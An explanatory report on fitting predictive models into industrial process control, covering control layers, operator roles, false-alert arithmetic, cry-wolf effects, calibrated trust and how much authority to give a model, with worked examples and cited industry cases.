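# Putting a predictive model into industrial control: dashboards, escalation, operator checks, override and audit

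## Control rooms, predictive models and the safeguards around them

Oil refineries, chemical plants, power grids and water works run day and night, mostly under automatic control. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures and flows, and computers adjust valves and pumps to keep those values where engineers want them. A small crew in a control room watches the screens and steps in when something goes wrong. Many companies have added predictive models, which are software trained on plant data to forecast an event or a value, or to recommend or make a change of setting.

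A predictive model can do well in tests and still be of little use in a control room. Upsets are rare, so even an accurate model may send more false alerts than true ones. An operator may ignore a correct forecast or follow a wrong one, and the plant may not have settled who makes the decision at night. Plants therefore add a dashboard, an escalation protocol, operator verification, an override with a fallback, and a post hoc audit. These safeguards are easier to understand once you know how a plant runs without the model.

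### The layers of control

The smallest unit of industrial control is the control loop. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it in its 2023 guide to operational technology (the computers and devices that monitor or move physical equipment). A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target value called the setpoint, and an actuator, such as a valve, makes the correction. For example, a reactor that should stay at 150 °C may be cooled by water running through a jacket around it. If the thermometer reads 152 °C, the controller opens the cooling valve a little further.

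The usual controller is a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, which repeatedly compares the measurement with the setpoint and moves the valve according to the gap between them. The gap's present size sets the immediate correction, its accumulation over time is used to remove any lingering offset, and its rate of change is used to damp overshoot. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) explains that most controllers in the chemical industry are PID controllers partly because most processes run close to a steady state, where a simple linear approximation of the plant is good enough. These controllers took over work that people used to do. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) traces process control back to about 1920, when large continuous plants outgrew the practice of posting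 one operator at each valve.

A basic loop handles one measurement and one valve. Anything engineers add on top of it is called advanced control, though Skogestad admits the term is relative. Some of it consists of simple elements that link loops together, for example by holding two flows in a fixed ratio. The other main approach is model predictive control, which uses a dynamic model of the process to calculate the best moves for several variables at once. It has been in industrial use since the mid-1970s, so prediction is not new to refineries. Above these there may be an optimiser that calculates the most economical operating point. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes how the optimiser passes its target setpoints to the model predictive controller, which passes commands to the basic controllers, which act on the plant within seconds.

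These automatic layers rest on assumptions about the plant. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, lists what can break them: severe disturbances, worn equipment, instruments out of service. Control then falls back on alarms and people. An alarm is a signal from the control system that a measured value has crossed a set limit and that an operator must respond. (A message from a predictive model is an alert, and the two words are worth keeping apart, because an alarm reports something that has already happened and an alert usually reports something that may.)

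The last automatic layer is the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves. When the process crosses a preset limit, this system brings it to a safe state, often by shutting it down. NIST notes that the safety system is often independent of the ordinary control system, so that a control system failure does not disable it, although some modern designs let the two communicate.

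Suppose, for illustration, that the reactor's alarm sounds at 160 °C and the safety instrumented system shuts the reactor down at 170 °C. If cooling fails and the temperature rises by half a degree a minute, the operator has twenty minutes between alarm and shutdown. A model that recognised the failure at 150 °C would add up to twenty minutes more. The main reason to forecast upsets is to gain that extra time, which helps only if people can use it to respond.

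### Where predictive models sit

Engineers often describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, a scheme from the 1990s that sorts equipment and networks into levels from the factory floor to the head office. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other agencies, uses the Purdue model to show where AI fits. According to this guidance, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

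| Purdue level | Equipment | Use of models, after CISA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of the data that models learn from |
| 1 | Local controllers for a process, cell or line | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens for a process or line | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
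| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian (the database of past measurements) | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and other AI for workflow, analysis and threat detection |

The level roughly indicates how close a model is to the process. A model inside a level 1 controller may affect the equipment directly, while a maintenance forecast at level 3 affects it only when somebody acts on the forecast.

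### The people

Job titles differ between companies, but the same roles recur. The board operator sits in the control room, watches one section of the plant on screen, responds to its alarms and changes its setpoints. The field operator, also called the outside operator, works among the equipment and can read a local gauge, listen to a pump or turn a valve by hand. Both report to a shift supervisor, who runs the crew and makes decisions that affect more than one section, such as cutting production.

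The process engineer, who knows the reasons for the setpoints and limits and studies upsets afterwards, usually works days. A predictive model adds another role, the model owner, who is responsible for the model's performance, for retraining it, and for withdrawing it when it no longer fits the plant. The owner may be a data scientist at head office or a supplier's employee who has never worked a night shift, and the people who rely on the model at night may never have met them.

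### Three jobs for a model

A model may estimate the chance of an event, such as the reactor temperature reaching 160 °C within the next forty minutes, but this estimate does not specify what the operator should do.

A model may instead recommend a new setting, such as reducing the reactor feed from 20 to 18 tonnes an hour. In this arrangement, called advisory mode, the operator still decides whether to make the change and carries it out.

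In closed-loop mode the model itself writes the new setting, 18 tonnes an hour, into the feed controller. Engineers fix the limits beforehand, and nobody approves the individual change. The model can do this without controlling the valves directly. Alhazmi tested this arrangement in a simulated chemical plant, using general-purpose reasoning models (language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer) instead of a model trained on plant data. They could adjust nine setpoints, switch on control loops that engineers had prepared, or start an approved procedure, but only ordinary controllers could move the valves. In 60 of the simulated runs the plant would have recovered unaided, so the right decision was to do nothing, but the models intervened in 40 of them. Only one of those interventions ended in a shutdown. Had the models only been giving advice, the unnecessary suggestions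 would have taken some of an operator's attention, but the operator could have rejected them.

The jobs therefore differ mainly in who can catch a mistake and how soon. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

### The five safeguards, and one alert

The dashboard shows operators the model's output and the information they need to judge it, such as recent trends and the state of the model's input data. The escalation protocol is the written rule for who must be told about an alert, by when, and who decides next if it remains unresolved. Operator verification means checking the model's output against evidence that does not come from the model before acting on it. CISA's examples of such evidence are human senses, separate temperature or vibration sensors, and voltage readings.

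An override occurs when a person or an automatic limit rejects, changes or stops what the model recommends or does. It needs a fallback, which is the conventional controller or manual procedure that takes over when the model stops or fails. In a post hoc audit, reviewers later use records to check what the model produced, what people did, and whether each was right.

The following imaginary alert passes through all of these safeguards. At 02:10 the reactor's model predicts a 70 per cent chance of reaching 160 °C within forty minutes and recommends cutting the feed by a tenth. The dashboard shows this beside the temperature trend, which is still flat at 150 °C. It also shows that the cooling-water flow meter's reading, which has dropped by a third, influenced the forecast most.

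The escalation protocol gives the board operator five minutes to acknowledge the alert and fifteen to resolve it, after which the decision passes to the shift supervisor. The operator acknowledges it at 02:12 and radios the field operator for an independent check, because the flow meter's trend would agree with the model, which uses data from the same meter. The field operator finds normal pressure on a mechanical gauge in the cooling line and the usual temperature on a separate thermometer where the water leaves the jacket, so the cooling is fine and the flow meter is faulty.

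At 02:22 the board operator rejects the feed cut, tells the supervisor, and switches the model off for this reactor, since its forecasts will stay wrong until somebody repairs the meter. In this fallback, the PID controller keeps holding 150 °C and the alarm at 160 °C still works. If the model had been running in closed-loop mode, it would already have cut the feed, and the fallback would also have required restoring the old setpoint.

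The following week, the process engineer and the model owner review the records. They classify the alert as false and the rejection as correct, note that the rejection took twelve minutes, and add a test that marks the forecast as doubtful whenever the flow meter and the outlet thermometer disagree. If the gauge had shown low pressure, a justified feed cut would have followed in the same twelve minutes, well before any alarm.

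### Why the arrangement is socio-technical

The outcome that night depended on a second thermometer, a field operator free to go and check it, a rule that allowed fifteen minutes, and a company that lets its operators refuse a recommendation. It depended very little on the model's accuracy. Researchers call such a system socio-technical because equipment, people, procedures and organisation together produce its outcome, and improving one of them alone may not improve the result. In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) describes the corresponding design method as the joint optimisation of technology, people's qualifications and organisational structures.

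Herrmann adds that management's rules take effect only to the extent that they become part of everyday practice, which is a reason to doubt any escalation protocol that exists only on paper. Operators also need calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how reliable the model is in the situation at hand, because too little trust wastes a useful model and too much can harm people or equipment.

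A refinery fire near Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022 shows how the parts affect one another, although the case concerns alarms rather than predictive models. The fire killed two employees, who were brothers, and the day's events caused about $597 million in property damage at the refinery, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* (2024). The equipment failed first. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, a drain valve leaked 63,625 pounds of naphtha, a flammable liquid, and workers steadied the plant by shutting down and bypassing several units. Later, a worker found a leaking seal on a crude oil pump and shut the pump down, and another pump sped up to maintain the flow. These failures made operation unstable, and liquid naphtha then entered piping meant only for gas.

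The brothers, who were an outside operator and a trainee, then acted under pressure, opening valves and removing a flange on a drum in the fuel gas system. Investigators identified this as the cause, according to The Chemical Engineer's *CSB releases final report on fatal bp-Husky Toledo refinery explosion*. The board's chairperson, Steve Owens, also pointed to procedures and to stop-work authority, the right of any employee to halt a job that looks unsafe. Chemistry World reports that BP had investigated a related incident in the same part of the refinery in 2019 but did not develop new safety measures to keep it from happening again.

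More than 3,700 alarms went off in the twelve hours before the fire, about five a minute, and they delayed the operators' response to the critical ones. A correct forecast of the overflow would have reached the control room as one more message among thousands of alarms.

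## Working out what the model's accuracy settles and what it leaves open

Before installing a model, a plant can estimate how many useful warnings and false alarms it will produce. For example, a model might monitor a steam header, the large pipe that distributes steam from the boilers to the rest of the plant. It checks the latest data every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year, and raises an alert if it predicts that the pressure is about to collapse. Suppose that 50 of these checks come just before a real upset and the other 52,510 do not.

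### Four measures of the same model

Sensitivity is the share of real upsets for which the model raises an alert. At 90 per cent sensitivity, the model catches 45 of the 50 upsets and misses 5. Specificity is the share of uneventful checks at which the model raises no alert. At 99 per cent specificity, it raises a false alert at about 525 of the 52,510 uneventful checks.

Accuracy is the share of all checks at which the model is right. Here that means 45 true alerts and 51,985 correct silences out of 52,560 checks, or 99.0 per cent. An operator who has just received an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are true, called the positive predictive value. Here it is 45 out of 570, or 7.9 per cent.

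| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity | Model that never alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts a year | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| False alerts a year | about 525 | about 53 | 0 |
| Missed upsets | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 98.99% | 99.89% | 99.90% |
| Share of alerts that are true | 7.9% | 46% | none to count |

The useless model in the last column never raises an alert, and it has the highest accuracy because nearly all the checks are uneventful. Raising specificity from 99 to 99.9 per cent removes nine false alerts in ten.

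The share of true alerts is low because upsets are rare. Before taking account of any alert, the odds of an upset at a given check are 50 to 52,510, or about 1 to 1,050. An alert is 90 times as likely before an upset as at other times (90 per cent against 1 per cent), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 12. The alert is quite informative because it raises the probability of an upset about eightyfold, but the starting probability, which statisticians call the base rate, is very low.

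People often ignore the base rate, even with professional training. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of breast cancer screening. If the test has 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, and 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, only about 7 per cent of those who test positive have it. Physicians asked for that figure have often given the sensitivity instead.

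Even an honest supplier's test can greatly overstate the share of alerts that will be true in the plant. Suppose the supplier tests the steam model on 500 records from before upsets and 500 from normal running. At the same sensitivity and specificity, the model gives 450 true alerts and 5 false ones, so 98.9 per cent of its alerts are true. In the plant, the figure will be 7.9 per cent. *Biosensors in precision livestock farming in dairy production*, which addresses the same problem in cow-monitoring sensors, recommends reporting the expected number of alerts at the real frequency of events. CISA likewise tells plant owners to find out how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones.

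All these figures treat each check as separate. But one sticking sensor may cause six false alerts in an hour, which an operator would experience as a single nuisance, so a plant should count episodes as well as alerts. Still, this model would produce roughly eleven alerts a week, fewer than one of them true, and a plant may run many such models.

### When a mostly false alert is worth acting on

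Suppose operators can respond to an alert by starting a standby boiler, which costs $2,000, and an upset they fail to prevent costs $100,000. Starting the boiler is worthwhile when the probability of an upset multiplied by the avoided loss exceeds $2,000. The break-even probability is $2,000 divided by $100,000, or 2 per cent.

An average alert from the steam model has a 7.9 per cent chance of being true, so acting on it costs $2,000 and avoids an expected loss of about $7,900. Over a year, acting on all 570 alerts costs $1.14 million and prevents $4.5 million of losses. The plant gains $3.36 million, even though about 12 in 13 alerts are false.

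Weather forecasters have used this rule for decades. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's fable. If six villagers run up the hill, they each lose an hour's work worth $10, or $60 in total. A wolf would eat perhaps three sheep worth $200 each, or $600 in total. The boy should therefore call whenever he puts the chance of a wolf above 10 per cent. As many as nine calls in ten could then be false, but the villagers in the story stopped responding much sooner.

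The same rule appears in other fields. *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (2023) uses it to decide when to replace a part, but notes that it is a simplification because it considers only one decision ahead. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), on alerts in cybersecurity centres, divides the cost of a false alert by the combined cost of a false alert and a miss. This also gives 2 per cent for the steam header, provided one subtracts from the cost of a miss the $2,000 that a timely response would have cost anyway, leaving $98,000.

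The rule depends on conditions that a plant should check. If the standby boiler prevents the loss only half the time, the avoided loss averages $50,000 and the threshold doubles to 4 per cent. The cost of acting has to include any danger in the action itself, such as starting a boiler in a hurry. If the model outputs a probability, it has to match how often upsets occur, so an upset should follow about one in ten of the alerts marked 10 per cent.

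Stricter settings also usually make a model miss more upsets, because it alerts less often. At these prices, moving from 99 to 99.9 per cent specificity would still be worthwhile if the model caught at least 36 of the 50 upsets. Many organisations would reject that trade without calculating whether it was worthwhile. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a fail-safe approach in nearly all safety-related workplaces, where designers set thresholds very low to miss as little as possible. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, people who helped govern a hospital's alerts said that quality and safety leaders had little tolerance for a missing alert, while the clinicians who received the alerts overrode most of them, appropriate or not.

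*Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, by Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, reports a laboratory experiment on what people would pay for warnings of different quality. When the event was rare, participants did not lower their offers enough to reflect the cost of false warnings. A manager choosing a model to predict rare upsets faces a similar choice and may make the same error.

### What false alerts do to the people who receive them

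The gain of $3.36 million assumes that operators respond to every alert. They may not, because false alerts distract them and interrupt their work, while the benefit of avoiding a loss goes to the company. After many false warnings, people tend to respond late or not at all, which is known as the cry-wolf effect.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how people respond to warnings in four laboratory experiments. The 256 participants did a quality-control task with a warning system alongside other work. The share of true warnings ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. When half or fewer were true and participants had no way to check whether a warning was true, most of them left a significant number unanswered. In an earlier experiment that the paper reviews, people responded quickly when at least 39 per cent of warnings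 were true but markedly more slowly at 25 per cent. In another, most participants responded to roughly the proportion of warnings that they believed to be true, a habit called probability matching.

An operator at the steam header who used probability matching would respond to 7.9 per cent of the alerts, the share that are true. Without knowing which were true, the operator would act on 45 alerts and prevent three or four upsets. The yearly gain would fall from $3.36 million to about $265,000, with no change in the model's accuracy.

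False alerts can also affect what people do when the model gives no alert. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alert comes, from reliance, which means continuing other work when none does. In principle, false alerts should reduce only compliance, and missed events should reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested 32 students who steered with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Some had no aid, some had a perfect one, and the others had one prone to either false alerts or misses. The aid prone to false alerts caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one, so 56 per cent of its alerts were true. Students using it were less accurate than those with no aid and took longer to report a failure, averaging 1.91 seconds against 0.82.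 They also steered worse while the aid was silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. The aid that missed 32 of the 40 failures did less harm, and students using it took 0.88 seconds on average to report a failure.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found a similar asymmetry among 60 students who searched blurred images for a digit with the help of a red or green signal. When 75 per cent of the red signals were right, participants did not rely on the green ones at all, even though 90 per cent of those were right. In every condition, participants did worse than they would have done by simply following the signals.

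If that carries over to the steam header, operators who learn to doubt the alerts will keep watching the pressure themselves, and the model will save them no attention. Yet its silences are right at all but 5 of 51,990 checks. (The opposite mistake, automation bias, would be to trust those silences so fully that nobody notices the five upsets that come without an alert.)

Evidence from real workplaces is less clear. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts from five control centres warning that aircraft were about to come too close. Of these, 47 per cent were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts did not respond more slowly to true alerts or fail to respond more often. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* also cites driving-simulator studies in which compliance stayed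 about the same at different rates of false warnings.

The air traffic result does not quite contradict the laboratory ones. Just over half of the controllers' alerts were true, against 7.9 per cent at the steam header, and the controllers, who can see the aircraft on radar, often acted before the alert came. Much worse rates occur in practice. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 such alerts in one West African system to be false, but this leaves open how the controllers responded.

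Being able to check the warnings may explain much of the difference. When Manzey and colleagues let participants check warnings against the underlying data, the cry-wolf effect shrank greatly, and it stayed small even when checking took more effort. But the result changed when participants had another task to do, which matters in a busy control room.

Checking alerts before acting on them can also raise the yearly gain. If reading a separate pressure gauge takes $200 worth of somebody's time and always gives the right answer, checking all 570 alerts costs $114,000 and acting on the 45 true ones costs $90,000. The yearly gain then rises from $3.36 million to about $4.3 million. A real check would sometimes be wrong, but it could make quite a few errors and still leave the gain above $3.36 million.

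Because steam upsets are rare, the plant would probably gain more from a better model or an easy check than from raising the alert threshold until people believe the alerts, even though raising it looks easier. Roulston and Smith modelled this by assuming that compliance falls as false warnings increase. In their simplest version, the best threshold was about 58 per cent even when acting cost almost nothing, close to the 60 per cent that the UK Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. But that version assumes that forecasts of 90 per cent are as common as forecasts of 10 per cent. When they made confident forecasts rare and users very intolerant of false warnings, the higher threshold saved less than 5 per cent.

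The wording of an alert makes some difference too. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss or take the risk. Giving players probabilities worked better than giving them flat recommendations at getting them to depart from their usual choice when they should. Flat recommendations suffered more from the cry-wolf effect, which Bolton and Katok attribute to their false certainty. Giving both kept most of the benefit of each. For a steam alert, that would mean showing "8 per cent" next to "start the standby boiler".

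### Policies that passed the tests and were still rejected

Operators also reject models that control a process, and here the published evidence is thinner. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe a system that their employer, Liveline Technologies, has run in car-parts factories since 2023. For each product, one model learns to simulate the process. A second, called a control policy, learns by trial and error in that simulation which setpoints to choose, while a conventional PID controller stands by as a fallback. Several candidate policies compete, and the one with the highest score goes forward:

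Score = 0.3 × reward + 0.2 × *C*pk − 0.5 × |Δ|

The reward is higher when the simulated product stays near its target and within its limits. *C*pk, a standard measure of process capability, is the distance from the average result to the nearest specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. The last term, Δ, is the average difference between the setpoints the policy suggests and those in the recorded production runs. Gu and colleagues call it the operator-trust term, and it has the largest weight.

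Gu and colleagues switched this term off at one factory for six months. Operators overrode 23 per cent of the policies deployed in that period, although every policy had met the accuracy and *C*pk thresholds. The researchers conclude that scoring must explicitly account for trust if operators are to accept a policy.

The result makes it plausible that a policy can pass every technical test and still fail with operators, but the number is weak evidence. It covers 15 policies at one site and comes from the company's internal dashboards. It also cannot be a share of 15, since three policies would be 20 per cent and four would be 27, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. If the true count was three, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 4 to 48 per cent. The paper does not report why operators objected. It also gives no override rate for policies chosen with the term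 switched on, so it is hard to know how much the term helped.

The name has a deeper problem, which is that the term measures closeness to existing practice, at best a rough stand-in for trust. As the formula is written, a policy that suggested temperatures five degrees too high half the time and five degrees too low the other half would have an average difference of zero and incur no penalty, though few operators would trust it.

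The term can also reject real improvements. For example, with all three quantities scaled from 0 to 1, a policy that scores 0.9 on reward and 0.9 on *C*pk but differs from current practice by 0.4 would total 0.25. A policy with scores of 0.7 and 0.7 and a difference of 0.1 would total 0.30 and be preferred. If operators have been running the line badly for years, the formula favours policies that stay close to what they already do. Liveline's policies did improve on a tuned PID controller, by 10 to 25 per cent in *C*pk, so the term does not rule out all improvement. But a large difference from practice might be better treated as a reason to test a policy carefully and explain it to the operators than as a fault.

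### Trust that matches the situation

Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy describe how a model performed on a particular set of past data, and they become outdated as the plant changes. They don't settle the questions of trust and governance, which are when people should act on the model's predictions, who decides, and what they should check first.

Calibrated trust connects a model's accuracy to how operators rely on it. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) calls the result of too little trust disuse and the result of too much trust misuse. Von Felten and colleagues define appropriate reliance case by case, as following advice when it is right and disregarding it when it is wrong.

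A model's accuracy doesn't settle whether people will take its advice when it is right, as one experiment shows. Forty-six people diagnosed fictitious patients, first alone and then with advice from two models. Participants saw each model give correct advice half the time, but one had learned from lopsided data and suggested dengue fever far too often. When participants had started with a wrong answer and the advice was right, they switched to it 55 per cent of the time with the balanced model and only 12 per cent with the lopsided one. They seem to have noticed the lopsided model's pattern and discounted its advice even when it was correct. The participants were members of the public using a website, so the percentages will not transfer to a control room, but operators also learn where a model tends to go wrong.

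The steam model could have this pattern. Suppose that 400 of its 525 false alerts, and 5 of its 45 true ones, come during start-up, when the pressure swings anyway. Then 40 of the 165 alerts in steady running are true, or 24 per cent. During start-up, 5 of 405 are true, or 1.2 per cent, which is below the 2 per cent threshold. Acting on the start-up alerts would cost $810,000 a year to prevent $500,000 of losses. An operator who ignored them and responded quickly at other times would have calibrated trust, but a manager who knew only the overall figure of 7.9 per cent might reprimand the operator for inconsistency.

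A plant has to decide some things that a test score can't settle, such as whether the model should run during start-up and who may switch it off. CISA advises defining clear roles for everyone involved and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to its non-AI systems. In its fictional example of a maintenance model for a generator, the success measures are plant outcomes: 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs. The example also requires false alarms to be rare and to come with context.

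### Whether procedures can make up for a poor model

A model builder could fairly reply that governance cannot fix poor accuracy, and the steam header case largely supports this. With 90 per cent specificity, the model would raise about 5,250 false alerts a year, and fewer than 1 in 100 alerts would be true. Acting on every alert would cost $10.6 million and prevent $4.5 million of losses. At these prices, doing so loses money once specificity falls below about 95.8 per cent.

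In theory, if the crew checked alerts at a cost of $200 each, even the 90 per cent model would leave the plant better off than no model. But they would have to make more than fourteen checks a day, nearly all of which would find nothing wrong, and the people in Dixon's experiment were worse off with an aid even though more than half of its alerts were true.

Missed upsets are harder still to deal with, because an escalation protocol or a check that begins with an alert can't start without one. If sensitivity were 50 per cent, 25 upsets a year would arrive with no alert, and only better instruments, better data or a better model could catch them. For a model this weak, the useful part of governance is the power to keep it out of the control room. To use that power, the plant has to set minimum figures for sensitivity and for the share of alerts that are true, at its own base rate, before the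 trial starts.

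## Deciding how much authority the model gets

Once a model meets its minimum performance figures, the plant has to decide how much authority to give it. It can let the model monitor the process, advise operators, act after an operator approves, or act on its own.

### Four levels of authority

A new model usually starts in shadow mode, where it runs on live data and the plant records its output but nobody acts on it. The next level is advisory mode, where operators enter any change by hand. The third level requires approval of each action. The model prepares a change, and the control system carries it out once an operator accepts. This saves effort but makes accepting a change easier than checking it. The highest level is closed-loop mode, where nobody approves individual changes.

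| Level | What the crew does | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Nothing; engineers compare the output with events later | New or recently changed models | Cannot show what the model's own actions would do |
| Advisory mode | Checks, decides and makes the change | Occasional recommendations, with time to check them | Adds work, so operators may ignore it |
| Approval of each action | Accepts or rejects a prepared change | Rare, serious moves that involve many settings | Accepting can become a habit |
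| Closed-loop mode | Supervises and can stop the model | Frequent, small, reversible moves with a good fallback | Mistakes reach the plant before anyone sees them |

Conventional advanced control went through similar stages. *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI*, an article on the industry blog itotinsider sponsored by a software vendor, puts the whole process at almost 30 years. In the 1970s, engineers ran simulations on mainframes and used the results as extra information. Live recommendations followed in the mid-1980s, and most operators overrode them at first. In the 1990s, the software began to change settings within narrow limits, and engineers found that its models drifted and needed constant care.

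A plant can also give one model different levels of authority in different conditions. For example, the steam-header model could give advice during steady running and return to shadow mode for each start-up, when its alerts are too often false to be worth acting on.

### Time, reversibility, consequence and fallback

Advice is useful only if the crew has time to act on it. In the imaginary night alert, the operator took twelve minutes to find out that the flow meter was faulty. With only ten minutes' warning, the operator would have had to cut the feed without knowing whether the forecast was right.

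When time is short, there is a reason to let the model act without waiting for an operator, but there is also no chance to catch its mistakes. For AI whose failure could significantly affect safety, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (Lee and White, 2024) distinguishes systems by whether people can verify the output within a reasonable time before acting on it. If they can't, the system must either work properly or have more robust equipment around it to contain a failure. The paper adds that for some uses the consequences may be so serious that AI would be very hard to justify. Lee and White wrote it with colleagues at the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators, but it is not formal guidance.

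Reversibility matters because it limits the harm a mistake can do. An operator can restore a reactor's feed a few minutes after a mistaken cut and lose only a little production, but restarting a compressor that the model shut down by mistake may take hours. The fallback matters too, because stopping the model helps only if the conventional controller or the crew can manage the plant in the state the model leaves it in.

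For the steam header, the right level of authority depends partly on how often operators check the alerts. If the model started the standby boiler itself after every alert (closed-loop mode), the plant would gain $3.36 million a year. If operators checked every alert first (advisory mode), it would gain about $4.3 million. But the plant gains nothing from an alert that nobody follows up, so advisory mode is better only if operators check at least 78 per cent of them. Below that, closed-loop mode is more profitable, provided that the boiler can safely start by itself eleven times a week. Two plants with the same model and prices could therefore reasonably choose different levels of authority.

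### What shadow mode can show

Shadow mode lets a plant count false alerts accurately. Once operators start acting on alerts, a correct alert followed by a good response looks much like a false one in the records, because no upset follows either.

The trial has to be long enough to include enough of the events the model is meant to predict. *BALLAST* (2026), which describes a security system that keeps altering a control system to confuse attackers, proposes fourteen days in shadow mode. The system may begin to act only after its prediction error has stayed below a fixed limit for seven days in a row. This is a good written criterion, but fourteen days would be too short for the steam header. The model would make 2,016 checks and about 20 false alerts, enough to distinguish it from a model with 90 per cent specificity, which would make about 200. But only about two upsets would occur, and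 a model that misses half of all upsets would still catch both a quarter of the time. Six months would bring about 25 upsets and a much more useful estimate of sensitivity.

Running a model beside the live plant, known as shadow running, can reveal faults that earlier tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested software upgrades for embodied agents such as robots. Shadow running caught 40 per cent of the detected faults after tests in an isolated environment had missed them. These included every case where the software became unstable when it retried a failed step.

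Shadow mode has a more basic limitation for models that choose settings, because a model can predict well without having learned the effects of changing those settings. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on data from a building's conventional controller. That controller followed fixed rules, so many of its settings hardly varied. The model learned to predict energy use well from the state of the building, but it often ignored the settings, so its predictions were a poor basis for choosing them.

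Their remedy was to test the model on questions with known answers. For example, they had it predict how energy use would change if the chilled-water setpoint rose or fell by half a degree, and compared the result with what cooling engineers expected. A plant could do the same with the reactor by having the model predict the effect of a small feed cut.

Replaying old data can show whether a piece of a controller's advice looks sensible, but not where a series of such decisions would have taken the plant. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) scores a controller's advice at each step of real past batches, but the next measurement always comes from the historical data, whatever the controller recommended.

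### Advice at Port Arthur

TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, has tested predictive models in advisory mode on its delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology* (2025) gives the unit's capacity as 56,000 barrels a day. Dips in steam pressure can trip a compressor, which shuts the unit down and sends gas to the flare. With enough warning, operators can cut off steam to less important equipment to keep the compressor running.

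The supplier, Honeywell (2025), announced that, by its own preliminary figures, its software had forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. According to Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025), the target was 10 to 15 minutes, but the team thought 15 to 25 minutes would be better. The check in the imaginary night alert also took 12 minutes, and because the 12-minute warning is an average, some warnings were presumably shorter. A crew at Port Arthur would need a much faster check, or would have to accept cutting off some steam without one.

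None of the published accounts gives the number of false alerts or missed dips, so the five successful forecasts can't show whether operators should rely on the model. Half of its alerts were true if it also gave five false ones, but only about one in thirteen if it gave sixty. A later report, Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026), says that the steam trial ran for a year from May 2025 and that operators acted on at least two alerts. It also mentions 85 per cent accuracy, but the wording leaves unclear whether this is the accuracy itself or an increase in it.

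The same report describes a model that the refinery dropped. It predicted levels in the coke drums, the large vessels that fill with coke in turn, with 75 per cent accuracy. Thomas Klein, a process control specialist at the refinery, explained that the decision to switch drums also depends on conditions the model did not cover. He saw strong potential in another model with about the same accuracy, which forecasts when to clean coke out of the heater tubes. Operators can use that forecast to plan work over a cycle of about four weeks, and it matched their experience. The two accuracy figures may not measure the same thing, but the comparison suggests that the decision a model supports matters more than its accuracy.

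Advice also has to give operators new information. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, describes mixed results from tests of an AI adviser. Dow's experts felt it offered little beyond what their monitoring tools already showed. Ashcraft thought less experienced staff might benefit more, but Dow had not given it to them because it cost too much for the value it delivered.

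### From advice to control

Between 2016 and 2018, Google moved its data-centre cooling from a system that recommended settings to one that applied them directly. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators prompted the change because they found carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. The later system chose new settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If an operator needed two minutes to check and enter each set, the job would take nearly ten hours a day.

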